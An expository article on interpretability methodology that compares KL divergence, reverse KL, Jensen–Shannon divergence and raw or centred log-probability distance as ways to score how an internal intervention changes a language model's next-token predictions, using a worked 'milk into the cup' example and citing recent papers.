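# KL divergence and log-probability distance as measures of how an internal intervention changes a language model's output

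## Model outputs, interventions and the two measures

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence and log-probability distance each measure, as a single number, how much a change inside a language model alters its predictions. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability of coming next to every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of words and pieces of words. Interpretability researchers, who study how these models work internally, often alter a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and compare its predictions before and after. KL divergence weights the change at each token by the probability the original model gave that token, while log-probability distance weights every token equally, however implausible it is in context. Because nearly all tokens are implausible in any given context, the two measures can rank the same two changes to the activations in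 opposite orders.

### From the final hidden state to log-probabilities

Most current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector after the last layer is the final hidden state, and the model predicts the next token from it alone.

The model first normalises the vector by dividing it by its overall scale and multiplying each coordinate by a learned weight. It then applies the unembedding, a linear map that turns the vector into one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Each token has its own unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised state, plus a constant bias in some models. Pythia-1B, one of the open models that Xu (2026) studied in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for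 Next-Token Prediction*, maps a state of 2,048 coordinates to 50,304 logits. Llama-3.1-8B has 128,256 logits and the Qwen3 models have 151,936. Because there are so many more logits than coordinates, a change to the state generally cannot move one logit alone, and almost any change moves all of them a little.

The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Writing $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$,

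$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}, \qquad \log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_s e^{z_s}.$$

The right-hand equation gives the token's log-probability, the natural logarithm of its probability. This equals the token's logit minus the normaliser, which is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits and is the same for every token.

Xu gives the example "She poured the milk into the", after which both "cup" and "glass" are likely. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.6 and "glass" 0.3, and the other 49,998 tokens share the remaining 0.1 equally, at about 2×10⁻⁶ each. These unlikely tokens are the tail. A real model would not spread the remainder so evenly, but doing so simplifies the arithmetic. Logits of 12.61 for "cup", 11.92 for "glass" and 0 for each tail token produce this prediction. The normaliser is then 13.12, and the log-probabilities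 are −0.51, −1.20 and −13.12.

Adding 5 to every logit changes the three values to 17.61, 16.92 and 5. Every exponential grows by the same factor, $e^5$, which cancels between the top and bottom of the softmax fraction. The normaliser also rises by 5, to 18.12, so the log-probabilities stay the same. This happens for any constant, so logits have no fixed zero point, and only the differences between them affect the prediction.

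Comparing raw logits can mislead, because adding the same constant to every logit changes the logits but not the probabilities. Adding 5 to all 50,000 logits, for example, moves the logit vector a Euclidean distance of about 1,118 and leaves every probability the same. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) encounters this problem when it compares the same model under two kernels (the low-level routines that do the arithmetic), one for training and one for inference. It uses the range of the logit differences, which a constant added to every logit doesn't affect. Log-probabilities also avoid the problem, because subtracting the normaliser removes the constant. However, each token's log-probability depends on every token's logit. If one token's logit rises and the rest don't change, the normaliser rises, and the log-probability of every other token falls by as much as the normaliser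 rose.

### What an intervention is

An intervention replaces, removes or adds to an activation while the model is processing an input. All downstream computation then uses the altered value. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "She poured the wine into the" and records the residual stream at the last position, halfway through the layers. She then runs the model on the matching sentence about milk and replaces the vector at the same position and layer with the recorded one. If "glass" then becomes more probable than "cup", the recorded vector probably carries information about the drink that affects the choice of vessel.

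There are many kinds of intervention. Xu replaces part of the final hidden state with its average over other documents, which erases whatever was specific to the current text. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) covers adding a direction $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to a hidden state. For small $\alpha$, the logits change in proportion to $\alpha$. In all of these cases the input text stays the same, so the original distribution $p$ and the perturbed distribution $q$ can be compared at each position.

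Comparing output probabilities token by token is impractical. Xu sorted the directions of the final hidden state into twenty groups and altered each group in turn on 1,024 documents. For Pythia-1B alone, this produced about a billion perturbed probabilities, not counting the random changes used as a baseline. Researchers also mostly use such data for ranking, to learn which component matters more or which of two approximations does less damage. Ranking requires one number per intervention, and any such number weights the tokens in some way, even if the person computing it never deliberately chose the weights.

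### The two definitions

The KL divergence from the original to the perturbed distribution is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \,(\log p_t - \log q_t).$$

The bracket is the drop in a token's log-probability, and the $p_t$ in front makes the sum an average of these drops over tokens drawn from the original distribution. KL is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A KL of 0.69 nats (ln 2) means that the intervention has halved the probability of a token drawn from $p$, on a geometric average. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), swaps the two distributions, so it averages over tokens drawn from the perturbed distribution and generally gives a different number. "KL" without qualification means the forward version, KL(p‖q).

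Raw log-probability distance is the Euclidean length, or L2 norm, of the change in the log-probabilities:

$$\lVert \log q - \log p \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t (\log q_t - \log p_t)^2}.$$

Both formulas use the same differences, apart from the sign, but the log-probability distance squares each one and does not weight it by a probability. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, and Xu use a centred version, which first subtracts the mean over the vocabulary.

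The distance is also in nats, since each of its entries is a difference of natural logarithms, but a distance of 0.2 nats is not equivalent to a KL of 0.2 nats. For a small added vector, the expansion in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* makes KL proportional to the square of the vector's strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples KL. It roughly doubles the distance, because the log-probabilities move roughly in proportion to the strength. The two measures can be compared by the order in which each ranks a set of interventions.

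The loss change often appears alongside these two measures. It is the rise in the negative log-probability of the token that came next in the text, or $\log p_y - \log q_y$ if that token is $y$. As Xu notes, KL is the average loss change when the next token is sampled from the original model. On real text, the loss change at a single position can be negative, because an intervention sometimes improves a prediction by accident.

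Both formulas describe one position in one text, so an experiment has to average them. KL is computed at each position and the mean is taken, which matches how Nielsen and colleagues define their KL, as an expectation over inputs. For the log-probability distance, one can average the distances themselves, or average their squares and take the root at the end, as Nielsen and colleagues do for their centred version. The two methods can rank interventions differently. Suppose one intervention produces distances of 1 and 7 at two positions and another produces 4.5 at both. The second has the larger plain mean (4.5 against 4) but the smaller root-mean-square (4.5 against 5), because squaring gives more weight to the few positions where an intervention has a large effect. An average "log-probability distance" is therefore ambiguous unless the experimenter states which convention is in use.

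### The 2024 exchange

In March 2024, wesg published *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* on the forum LessWrong. The post studied sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. It reported that putting the rebuilt activation back into the model changed its predictions more than a random error of the same length did. The post measured this change by both KL and loss, but preferred KL because a faithful reconstruction should preserve the probabilities of all tokens, and the loss depends only on the probability of the true next token. Two models could have the same loss because they give the correct token the same probability, yet disagree about every other leading candidate.

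A commenter doubted that anyone should want an SAE to be that faithful. They thought that if the reconstruction makes the model give the correct token a much lower probability, the difference is probably behaviour worth explaining, but that differences on "other random tokens" might just be noise that researchers should ignore. They were torn about cases where the model is confidently wrong and the reconstruction changes how it is wrong.

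The reply was that KL is a good trade-off because it mostly ignores changes to tokens that the original model considered unlikely. The alternative mentioned was "something more cursed like log prob L2 distance". The worry was also given as a reason to have good baselines, to find where the noise floor is.

The comment and the reply differ on which tokens count as noise. The commenter's doubts cover every token except the correct one. In the milk sentence, if the next word is "cup", they cover "glass", which had a probability of 0.3. The reply discounts only tokens to which the original model gave low probability, so "glass" still counts and the 49,998 others mostly do not. This at least partly addresses the commenter's concern about a confidently wrong model. Such a model gives high probability to wrong tokens, so KL reflects a change among them that the loss change may miss.

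The reply doesn't show that changes to unlikely tokens are uninteresting. The KL formula gives these tokens little weight, but whether changes to them are interesting depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous output would presumably care about them.

### Three changes to one prediction

We can test the arithmetic on three changes that an intervention might make to the milk sentence's original distribution, given above.

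Change A swaps the probabilities of the two leading candidates. "Cup" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, "glass" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the tail doesn't change. The logit of "cup" falls by ln 2, about 0.69, and the logit of "glass" rises by the same amount.

Change B raises the logit of a single tail token by ln 100, about 4.6, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The token's probability rises from about two in a million to about two in ten thousand. This increases the normaliser, which lowers the probability of every other token by about 0.02% in relative terms.

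Change C doubles the probability of each of the 49,998 tail tokens, which raises the tail's total probability from 0.1 to 0.2. The probabilities of "cup" and "glass" fall by the same factor to compensate. An intervention would produce this change by raising every tail logit by about 0.81.

| Probability of | Original | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.59988 | 0.5333 |
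| "glass" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.29994 | 0.2667 |
| the tail token that B raises | 0.000002 | 0.000002 | 0.0002 | 0.000004 |
| the other 49,997 tail tokens together | 0.099998 | 0.099998 | 0.09998 | 0.199996 |

Someone who repeatedly sampled the next word would notice A almost at once, because "cup" would appear in three draws out of ten instead of six. C would take a little longer to notice, because the share of draws that are neither "cup" nor "glass" would rise from one in ten to one in five. Under B, the raised token would appear about once in 5,000 draws instead of once in 500,000, so a casual sampler would most likely never see it.

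## How KL divergence weights each token

The table gives each token's term in the KL sum, $p_t(\log p_t - \log q_t)$, for the three changes in the milk example. Change A swaps the probabilities of "cup" and "glass", B makes one tail token a hundred times as likely, and C doubles the probability of the whole tail.

| Contribution to KL, in nats | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | 0.4159 | 0.000119 | 0.0707 |
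| "glass" | −0.2079 | 0.000059 | 0.0353 |
| the tail token that B raises | 0 | −0.000009 | −0.000001 |
| the other 49,997 tail tokens together | 0 | 0.000020 | −0.0693 |
| **KL** | **0.208** | **0.00019** | **0.037** |

A's KL is about 1,100 times B's and nearly six times C's. But the largest change in log-probability is in B, where one token rises by 4.6, while no token in A or C changes by more than 0.69. The original model gave that token a probability of two in a million, so its rise contributes only −0.000009 nats to the KL. Most of B's KL comes from "cup" and "glass", whose log-probabilities each fell by 0.0002.

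### Why the total is never negative

KL divergence is never negative, even though a token that gains probability contributes a negative term. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) estimate KL over whole texts by sampling, and they discuss how an unlucky sample can give a negative estimate because individual log-ratios can have either sign. At a single token position, sampling is unnecessary because a computer can add up the terms for the whole vocabulary.

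The proof rests on the inequality $\log x \le x - 1$, which holds because the logarithm curve lies below its tangent line at $x = 1$. Writing $r_t = q_t/p_t$ for the factor by which a token's probability changes,

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log r_t \;\le\; \sum_t p_t (r_t - 1) = \sum_t q_t - \sum_t p_t = 0.$$

The last step works because both distributions sum to one. If some tokens gain probability, others must lose the same amount, and the losses always add at least as much to the total as the gains subtract.

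Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, uses the same inequality to build an estimator whose every term is non-negative. Since $\sum_t p_t(r_t - 1)$ is zero, adding it to KL changes nothing:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t\,(r_t - 1 - \log r_t).$$

The totals for A, B and C stay the same, but the contributions differ considerably. In B, the raised token now accounts for nearly all of the 0.00019 nats. In C, the tail accounts for 0.031 of the 0.037 nats. Attributing part of a KL value to a particular token is therefore risky, because the share depends on how one writes the sum.

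Schulman's version also makes it easier to see how strong the down-weighting is. If a token becomes many times more likely, $r_t$ is much larger than the other terms in the bracket, so the token contributes about $p_t r_t$, which equals $q_t$. A tail token that ends up with a probability of 0.0002 thus adds a little under 0.0002 nats, and it would add about the same if its starting probability were a thousand times lower.

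### The small-change form

For small changes, KL reduces to a variance. Write $\delta_t$ for the change in token $t$'s logit and $\bar\delta = \sum_t p_t \delta_t$ for the average change under the original distribution. Let $d_t = \delta_t - \bar\delta$, so that the $d_t$ average to zero under $p$. Subtracting the constant $\bar\delta$ from every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so

$$q_t = \frac{p_t\, e^{d_t}}{\sum_s p_s e^{d_s}}, \qquad \log p_t - \log q_t = \log \sum_s p_s e^{d_s} - d_t.$$

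Averaging the right-hand equation under $p$ removes $d_t$ and leaves an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \log \sum_t p_t\, e^{d_t}.$$

When the $d_t$ are small, $e^{d_t}$ is approximately $1 + d_t + d_t^2/2$. Weighted by $p$, the ones add up to one and the $d_t$ to zero, so the sum is about $1 + \tfrac12 \sum_t p_t d_t^2$. The logarithm of one plus a small number is about that number, which gives

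$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \approx \tfrac12 \sum_t p_t d_t^2 = \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta).$$

Xu calls this half-variance the Fisher term. Suppose a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass", and an intervention raises one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowers the other by $\epsilon$. The Fisher term is then $\epsilon^2/2$. In Xu's comparison, the same logit changes at two improbable tokens give a Fisher term of almost zero.

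There is an equivalent form in log-probabilities. From the equations above, the change in a token's log-probability is exactly $d_t - \mathrm{KL}$, and therefore

$$\tfrac12 \sum_t p_t (\log q_t - \log p_t)^2 = \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}^2.$$

The extra $\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}^2$ is negligible when KL is small, so for small changes KL is half the sum of the squared log-probability changes, with each square weighted by $p_t$. Raw log-probability distance adds up the same squares without the weights.

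Schulman recommends this weighted square as a low-variance way to estimate KL from samples, and tests it on pairs of normal distributions. The estimate is 0.2% too high when the true KL is 0.005 and 25% too high when it is 0.5. Both errors follow from the formula above, because the half-variance equals KL exactly for two normal distributions that differ only in their mean, which makes the relative error half of KL.

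The running example shows where the approximation fails:

| | KL | Fisher term | Half the weighted squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.216 |
| Change B | 0.000189 | 0.000021 | 0.000021 |
| Change C | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The Fisher term is 6% too low for A, about a fifth too low for C, and too low by a factor of nine for B, even though B has by far the smallest KL. The approximation is accurate only when the logit change is small for every token that matters to the sum, and B's one logit change is 4.6. The exponential of 4.6 is about 100, but $1 + d + d^2/2$ gives only about 16. The Fisher term therefore gives newly likely tokens even less weight than KL does, and it counts A about 9,200 times as much as B.

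Real interventions usually spread their effect over many tokens, and in those cases the approximation is much more accurate. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights and compared the resulting KL with the second-order prediction. Below 0.25 nats the prediction was at most 15% off, but above 2 nats the measured KL was typically 1.4 times the predicted value. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reports a similar test for changes to activations, with 64 random directions and 14 strengths at each activation, and the predicted KL again closely tracked the observed KL.

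A distance between log-probabilities can give likely tokens more weight even without an explicit $p_t$ in its formula. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B by the log-probabilities they give to the tokens that occur in a text. The squared distance between these lists of log-probabilities, after centring, had a correlation of 0.893 with the KL between the models, summed over the tokens of each text. This distance is unweighted, but likely tokens occur in text more often than unlikely ones, so they contribute to it more often.

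### KL and the most probable token

A KL of 0.2 nats is easier to interpret alongside total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and it is 0.3 for change A, 0.0002 for B and 0.1 for C. Under Pinsker's inequality, KL is at least twice the square of total variation. For A, this lower bound is 0.18 nats, not far below the actual 0.208.

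*ProvenAI* (2026) uses the inequality to show that when a model is confident, changing its top token requires a substantial KL. If the original model gives its top token a probability of 0.9 and the perturbed model gives another token the highest probability, the original top token must have fallen to 0.5 or below. At least 0.4 of probability has moved, so KL is at least 0.32 nats. KL can also be positive when the top token stays the same, as it does under change C.

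Felicio measured how often the top token changes for a given KL, using 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions with a new top token was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL grows with the square of the logit changes, so estimating this share from KL required taking a square root first, and the conversion factor still varied fourfold between models and texts.

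Felicio traces most of that variation to averaging. Suppose one intervention has a KL of 0.01 nats at every position, and another has 1 nat at one position in a hundred and zero elsewhere. Both average 0.01 nats. But the typical size of the logit changes scales with the square root of KL, and the average square root is 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second, so the first would probably change more top tokens. On maths problems, where most tokens are near-certain and a few positions account for the divergence, Felicio found that fewer top tokens changed than on ordinary text at the same KL.

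This mostly affects comparisons across different texts or models. Felicio took pairs of compressed models whose rates of changed top tokens differed by at least 10%, and measured how often the model with more changes had the lower KL. This happened in 0.2% of pairs with the same text and original model, and in 10.8% of pairs across models and texts.

### When unlikely tokens become likely

Consider a set of tokens to which the original model gives a negligible total probability $\varepsilon$, and suppose that after an intervention the set has probability $m$. This might be a set of foreign-language words, or the openings of some unwanted reply. KL splits exactly into two parts: the KL between the group totals, and an average of the KLs within each group, weighted by the group's original probability. Neither part can be negative, so KL is at least the first part:

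$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-m} - \varepsilon \ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon}.$$

The last term approaches zero as $\varepsilon$ does, even though its logarithm grows. This leaves $-\ln(1-m)$, which is 0.01 nats for $m = 0.01$ and 2.3 nats for $m = 0.9$. KL comes close to this minimum when every token outside the set loses the same fraction of its probability, as happens under the softmax if the set's logits rise and the others don't change.

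When a set of tokens starts out very unlikely, its exact starting probability barely affects KL. If the set ends at 1%, KL is 0.01004 nats when the set started at one in a million and 0.01005 when it started at one in a trillion, because KL mainly reflects the probability that the other tokens lost. Tokens that were unlikely in the original model can still produce a large KL if they end up with most of the probability, but changes that leave them unlikely add little.

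The same split into groups justifies a common shortcut, which is to compute KL from the most likely tokens plus a single entry for everything else. This omits only the part of KL that comes from probability moving among the pooled tokens. Felicio did this with the original model's 64 most likely tokens. KL over the full vocabulary was a median of 1.003 times as large, so the omitted part accounted for about 0.3% of KL in these models.

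Steering experiments suggest that very improbable tokens rarely become likely while a model still writes fluently. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, at steering strengths that kept fluency at 0.8 of its maximum, the 2.5% of tokens that were most likely before the intervention received about 94.5% of all the probability gained. This evidence is limited because 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, and nearly all of those are improbable in most contexts.

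### Reverse KL

Because reverse KL takes its weights from the perturbed distribution, a token that the intervention has made likely has a substantial weight, and its log-ratio includes how unlikely it used to be. With the same set of newcomers, and the other tokens again losing equal fractions, reverse KL is

$$m \ln\frac{m}{\varepsilon} + (1-m)\ln\frac{1-m}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For a set whose probability ends at 1%, this is 0.082 nats if the probability started at 10⁻⁶ and 0.220 nats if it started at 10⁻¹². Each further tenfold reduction in the starting probability adds another 0.023 nats, without limit.

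In the running example, reverse KL for change B is 0.00072 nats, almost four times the forward value. For C it rises only from 0.037 to 0.044. For A it stays at 0.208, because A swaps two probabilities and a swap gives the same KL in both directions. Reverse KL for A is still about 290 times that for B, so reversing the direction narrows the gap between them but leaves it large.

Forward KL also grows without bound as a token's probability falls toward zero. If "glass" falls from 0.3 to 10⁻⁶, forward KL is 3.5 nats, and if it falls to 10⁻¹², forward KL is 7.7 nats. Someone sampling from the model would almost never see "glass" in either case. Reverse KL is 0.36 nats both times.

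The choice between forward and reverse KL depends on which model's predictions matter. Felicio uses forward KL to measure how compression changes the original model's predictions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally uses reverse KL as a penalty to keep the trained model close to a reference model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that this penalty is large when the trained model puts probability where the reference model would not, which makes it suitable when the concern is strange new outputs.

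Papers don't always name the direction of the KL, so readers have to check the order of the arguments. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) swapped activations between sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses. Their score puts the swapped distribution first, which makes it a reverse KL. They divide it by the KL from the swapped distribution to the distribution for the sentence that supplied the activation.

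### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the choice of direction. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,M).$$

Exchanging $p$ and $q$ doesn't change the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their average $M$ gives each token at least half its probability under either distribution, so neither $p_t/M_t$ nor $q_t/M_t$ can exceed two, and the divergence can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The table compares the measures when a set of tokens with negligible initial probability rises to a total probability of $m$, and all other tokens again lose equal fractions of theirs.

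| Final probability $m$ | Forward KL | Reverse KL, from 10⁻⁶ | Reverse KL, from 10⁻¹² | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.220 | 0.0035 |
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.06 | 2.44 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.2 | 13.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 24.5 | 0.53 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, which is useful when a few extreme cases could dominate an average. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age change a model's film recommendations. The first token of a culturally specific title may have substantial probability with the hint and almost none without it, which can make KL arbitrarily large. They chose Jensen–Shannon divergence for this reason and because it is symmetric. In the high-divergence cases they inspected, the top 20 tokens, from vocabularies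 of 33,000 to 152,000, contributed over 90% of the total. Jensen–Shannon divergence in these cases therefore also depends mainly on a few tokens, though a token can contribute heavily by being likely in either distribution.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, give similar reasons for using it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. More than 83% of the positions in their data had a divergence near zero with one training method, and more than 98% with another, so a few very large values could have dominated the average.

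Because Jensen–Shannon divergence is bounded, it makes large changes hard to tell apart. In the table, raising $m$ from 0.5 to 0.9 more than triples forward KL but multiplies Jensen–Shannon divergence by only about 2.4, and beyond that it can increase only a little further. For small changes, it is approximately a quarter of KL and gives almost the same ranking. It also gives little weight to isolated tail tokens. Change A has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.051 nats and change B has one of 0.000064 nats, a ratio of about 790.

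### Zero probabilities and smoothing

A token with $p_t = 0$ contributes nothing to forward KL, because $x \log x$ tends to zero as $x$ approaches zero. But if $q_t = 0$ and $p_t$ is positive, KL is infinite. A softmax over finite logits never produces an exact zero, so in practice zeros come from rounding or truncation.

Meng and colleagues mostly compared distributions after top-p truncation, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability and sets the rest to zero. KL may be undefined when a token is kept in one distribution but not the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite because it compares each distribution with their average, $M$, which is positive wherever either distribution is.

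Another remedy is to add a small constant, epsilon, to the probabilities before taking logarithms. This prevents the infinity but makes the result depend on the constant. If "glass" falls from 0.3 to exactly zero, its term is 3.8 nats with an epsilon of 10⁻⁶ and 6.5 nats with 10⁻¹⁰, even though the model is the same in both cases. A large epsilon also distorts the tail. Adding 10⁻⁶ to every token's probability in the running example would raise each tail probability by half.

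Even with an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰, Scott and colleagues got non-finite KL values in the final layers of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, where some predictions were nearly certain. Numerical precision is one possible cause. In 16-bit fp16, the smallest positive number is about 6×10⁻⁸, so an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰ rounds to zero. Scott and colleagues dropped the non-finite values and switched to rank-based statistics. The dropped values were the most extreme divergences in the data, so, as they point out, the ranks understate how far the late layers diverge.

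An epsilon is usually unnecessary when the full logits are available. Subtracting the normaliser from each logit gives the log-probability directly, without computing a probability that might round to zero. A number format that can't represent $e^{-40}$ can still store a log-probability of −40.

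## How log-probability distance weights each token

A token's contribution to log-probability distance depends only on the ratio by which its probability changes. If a token goes from 0.4 to 0.8, its log-probability rises by ln 2, about 0.69, which adds 0.48 to the squared distance. A token that goes from 10⁻⁹ to 2×10⁻⁹ also adds 0.48. In Schulman's form of KL, where every term is non-negative, the doubling from 0.4 contributes 0.12 nats and the doubling from 10⁻⁹ contributes about 3×10⁻¹⁰.

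Very unlikely tokens make up nearly the whole vocabulary. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits of ten models from highest to lowest. Over the top 2,000 tokens, the logit at rank $r$ was close to $\mu - \alpha \log r$, with a slope $\alpha$ of about 1.4 to 1.7, so probability falls roughly as $r^{-\alpha}$. If this held for a whole vocabulary of 50,000 tokens with a slope of 1.5, the top 500 tokens would have 97% of the probability, and the token at rank 25,000 would have a probability of about 10⁻⁷. Suppose an intervention then changes every log-probability by the same amount, some up and some down. The tokens outside the top 500 would contribute 99% of the squared distance, even though they had only 3% of the probability before the intervention.

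The distance also grows with vocabulary size. If every log-probability moves up or down by 0.1, the distance is 22 for Pythia-1B, which has 50,304 tokens, and 39 for a Qwen3 model, which has 151,936. Dividing by $\sqrt V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, gives the root-mean-square change per token, which is easier to compare between models.

### The shift that all tokens share

The tail can dominate raw log-probability distance partly because every token has equal weight. The normaliser also contributes, and its effect can be large even when no tail logit has changed.

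Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.99, and the other 49,999 tokens share the remaining 0.01. An intervention lowers the top token's logit by 0.70 and leaves the other logits alone. The top token's probability falls to 0.98, so the other tokens now share 0.02 and each one's probability doubles. The log-normaliser has fallen by 0.69, which raises the log-probability of every token in the tail by the same amount. The raw distance is about 155, although only one logit changed and KL is 0.003 nats.

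The distance would also be 155 if the top token's probability fell from 0.999 to 0.998, because the tail's probability would again double. If the top token's probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the tail's would grow by only a fifth and the distance would be 41, even though KL would be higher, at 0.020 nats. An average of raw distances over many positions can therefore depend mostly on positions where the top token's probability started near 1 and fell slightly.

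Some algebra separates this shared shift from everything else. Let $\ell_t = \log q_t - \log p_t$ be the change in token $t$'s log-probability, and let $\bar\ell$ be its plain mean over the vocabulary. Writing each change as $(\ell_t - \bar\ell) + \bar\ell$ and squaring gives a cross term that sums to zero, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. This leaves

$$\sum_t \ell_t^2 = \sum_t (\ell_t - \bar\ell)^2 + V\,\bar\ell^{\,2}.$$

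The change in a log-probability is the change in the logit, $\delta_t$, minus the change in the normaliser. The normaliser changes by the same amount for every token, so subtracting the mean removes it, and $\ell_t - \bar\ell$ equals $\delta_t$ minus the mean logit change. In words,

$$\text{raw distance}^2 = \text{centred logit distance}^2 + V \times (\text{mean change in log-probability})^2.$$

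In the example with the top token at 0.99, the centred distance is 0.70, the change in the one logit that moved. Nearly all of the full distance of 155 comes from the mean change of 0.69, because the factor $V$ multiplies the square of that mean.

The table shows this for the three changes in the milk example. Change A swaps the probabilities of "cup" and "glass", B makes one tail token a hundred times as likely, and C doubles the probability of the whole tail.

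| | KL, in nats | Raw distance | Mean change in log-probability | Centred distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 0.208 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Change B | 0.00019 | 4.61 | −0.0001 | 4.61 |
| Change C | 0.037 | 155 | 0.693 | 1.15 |

From largest to smallest, the order is A, C, B under KL; C, B, A under raw distance; and B, C, A under centred distance. C comes first under raw distance almost entirely because of the shared shift. Lowering the logits of "cup" and "glass" by 0.81 each would produce exactly the same probabilities as raising all 49,998 tail logits by 0.81, and centred distance reflects the smaller change.

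Centring removes the effect of the normaliser but still weights every token equally. It doesn't help with B, where one tail logit moved a long way and the normaliser hardly changed. In this example, the order given by the centred distance is exactly the reverse of the order given by KL.

Xu shows the remaining difference by writing both measures as sums over pairs of tokens:

$$\text{centred distance}^2 = \frac1V \sum_{t<s} (\delta_t - \delta_s)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_p(\delta) = \sum_{t<s} p_t\,p_s\,(\delta_t - \delta_s)^2.$$

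The Fisher term, the small-change approximation to KL, is half of the variance on the right. The milk example has about 1.25 billion pairs of tokens. Centred distance weights them all equally, but the Fisher term gives the pair "cup" and "glass" a weight of 0.18, about 45 billion times the weight of a pair of tail tokens.

Some papers instead report the mean squared error between raw logits, which also counts any constant offset between the two sets. *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching* (2025) objects to training a small model on this error because it forces the small model to match an arbitrary constant in the large model's logits. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), which tracks how predictions change during a model's reasoning, removes the constant before measuring logit differences.

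### The Aitchison distance

The centred logit distance is known in the statistics of proportions as the Aitchison distance. Statisticians use it for data in which only the relative sizes of the parts matter, such as the mix of bacteria in a gut sample. A sequencing machine counts DNA fragments from each species, but *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) explains that the total count mostly reflects how deeply the machine sequenced the sample. Sequencing ten times as many fragments multiplies every count by about ten and leaves the ratios between species roughly unchanged. Similarly, adding a constant to every logit multiplies all the exponentiated logits by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same.

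John Aitchison's solution was to work with logarithms of ratios. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) describes several versions, including the centred log-ratio, which divides each part by the geometric mean of all the parts before taking the logarithm. For a next-token prediction this is

$$\mathrm{clr}_t(p) = \log p_t - \frac1V\sum_s \log p_s = z_t - \frac1V\sum_s z_s,$$

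so it equals the logit minus the mean logit. The Aitchison distance is the Euclidean distance between two such vectors. The mean change in log-probability that it leaves out is the change in the logarithm of the geometric mean.

The same logit change gives the same Aitchison distance in every context, whereas the raw distance also depends on the original probabilities. Lowering one logit by 0.70 gives an Aitchison distance of 0.70 whether the token was likely or not. The raw distance for that change is 155 if the token's probability was 0.99, but only about 0.70 if the token was very unlikely.

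Equal weights are also a choice in the statistics of proportions. *Compositional data analysis* (2021) defines both weighted and unweighted distances between samples. In *Amalgamations in a hierarchy as a way of variable selection* (2025), the weights are positive and sum to one, and the unweighted version gives each of $J$ parts a weight of $1/J$. If the weights are the original probabilities, the squared distance becomes the variance of the logit changes under $p$, which is twice the Fisher term. The main difference is that statisticians assign the weights in advance, whereas a language model's probabilities change with context.

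### What a metric allows

A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical distributions, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the centred logit distance is a metric, and that its root mean square over many inputs is too. Raw log-probability distance is also a metric, because it is the Euclidean distance between two lists of log-probabilities.

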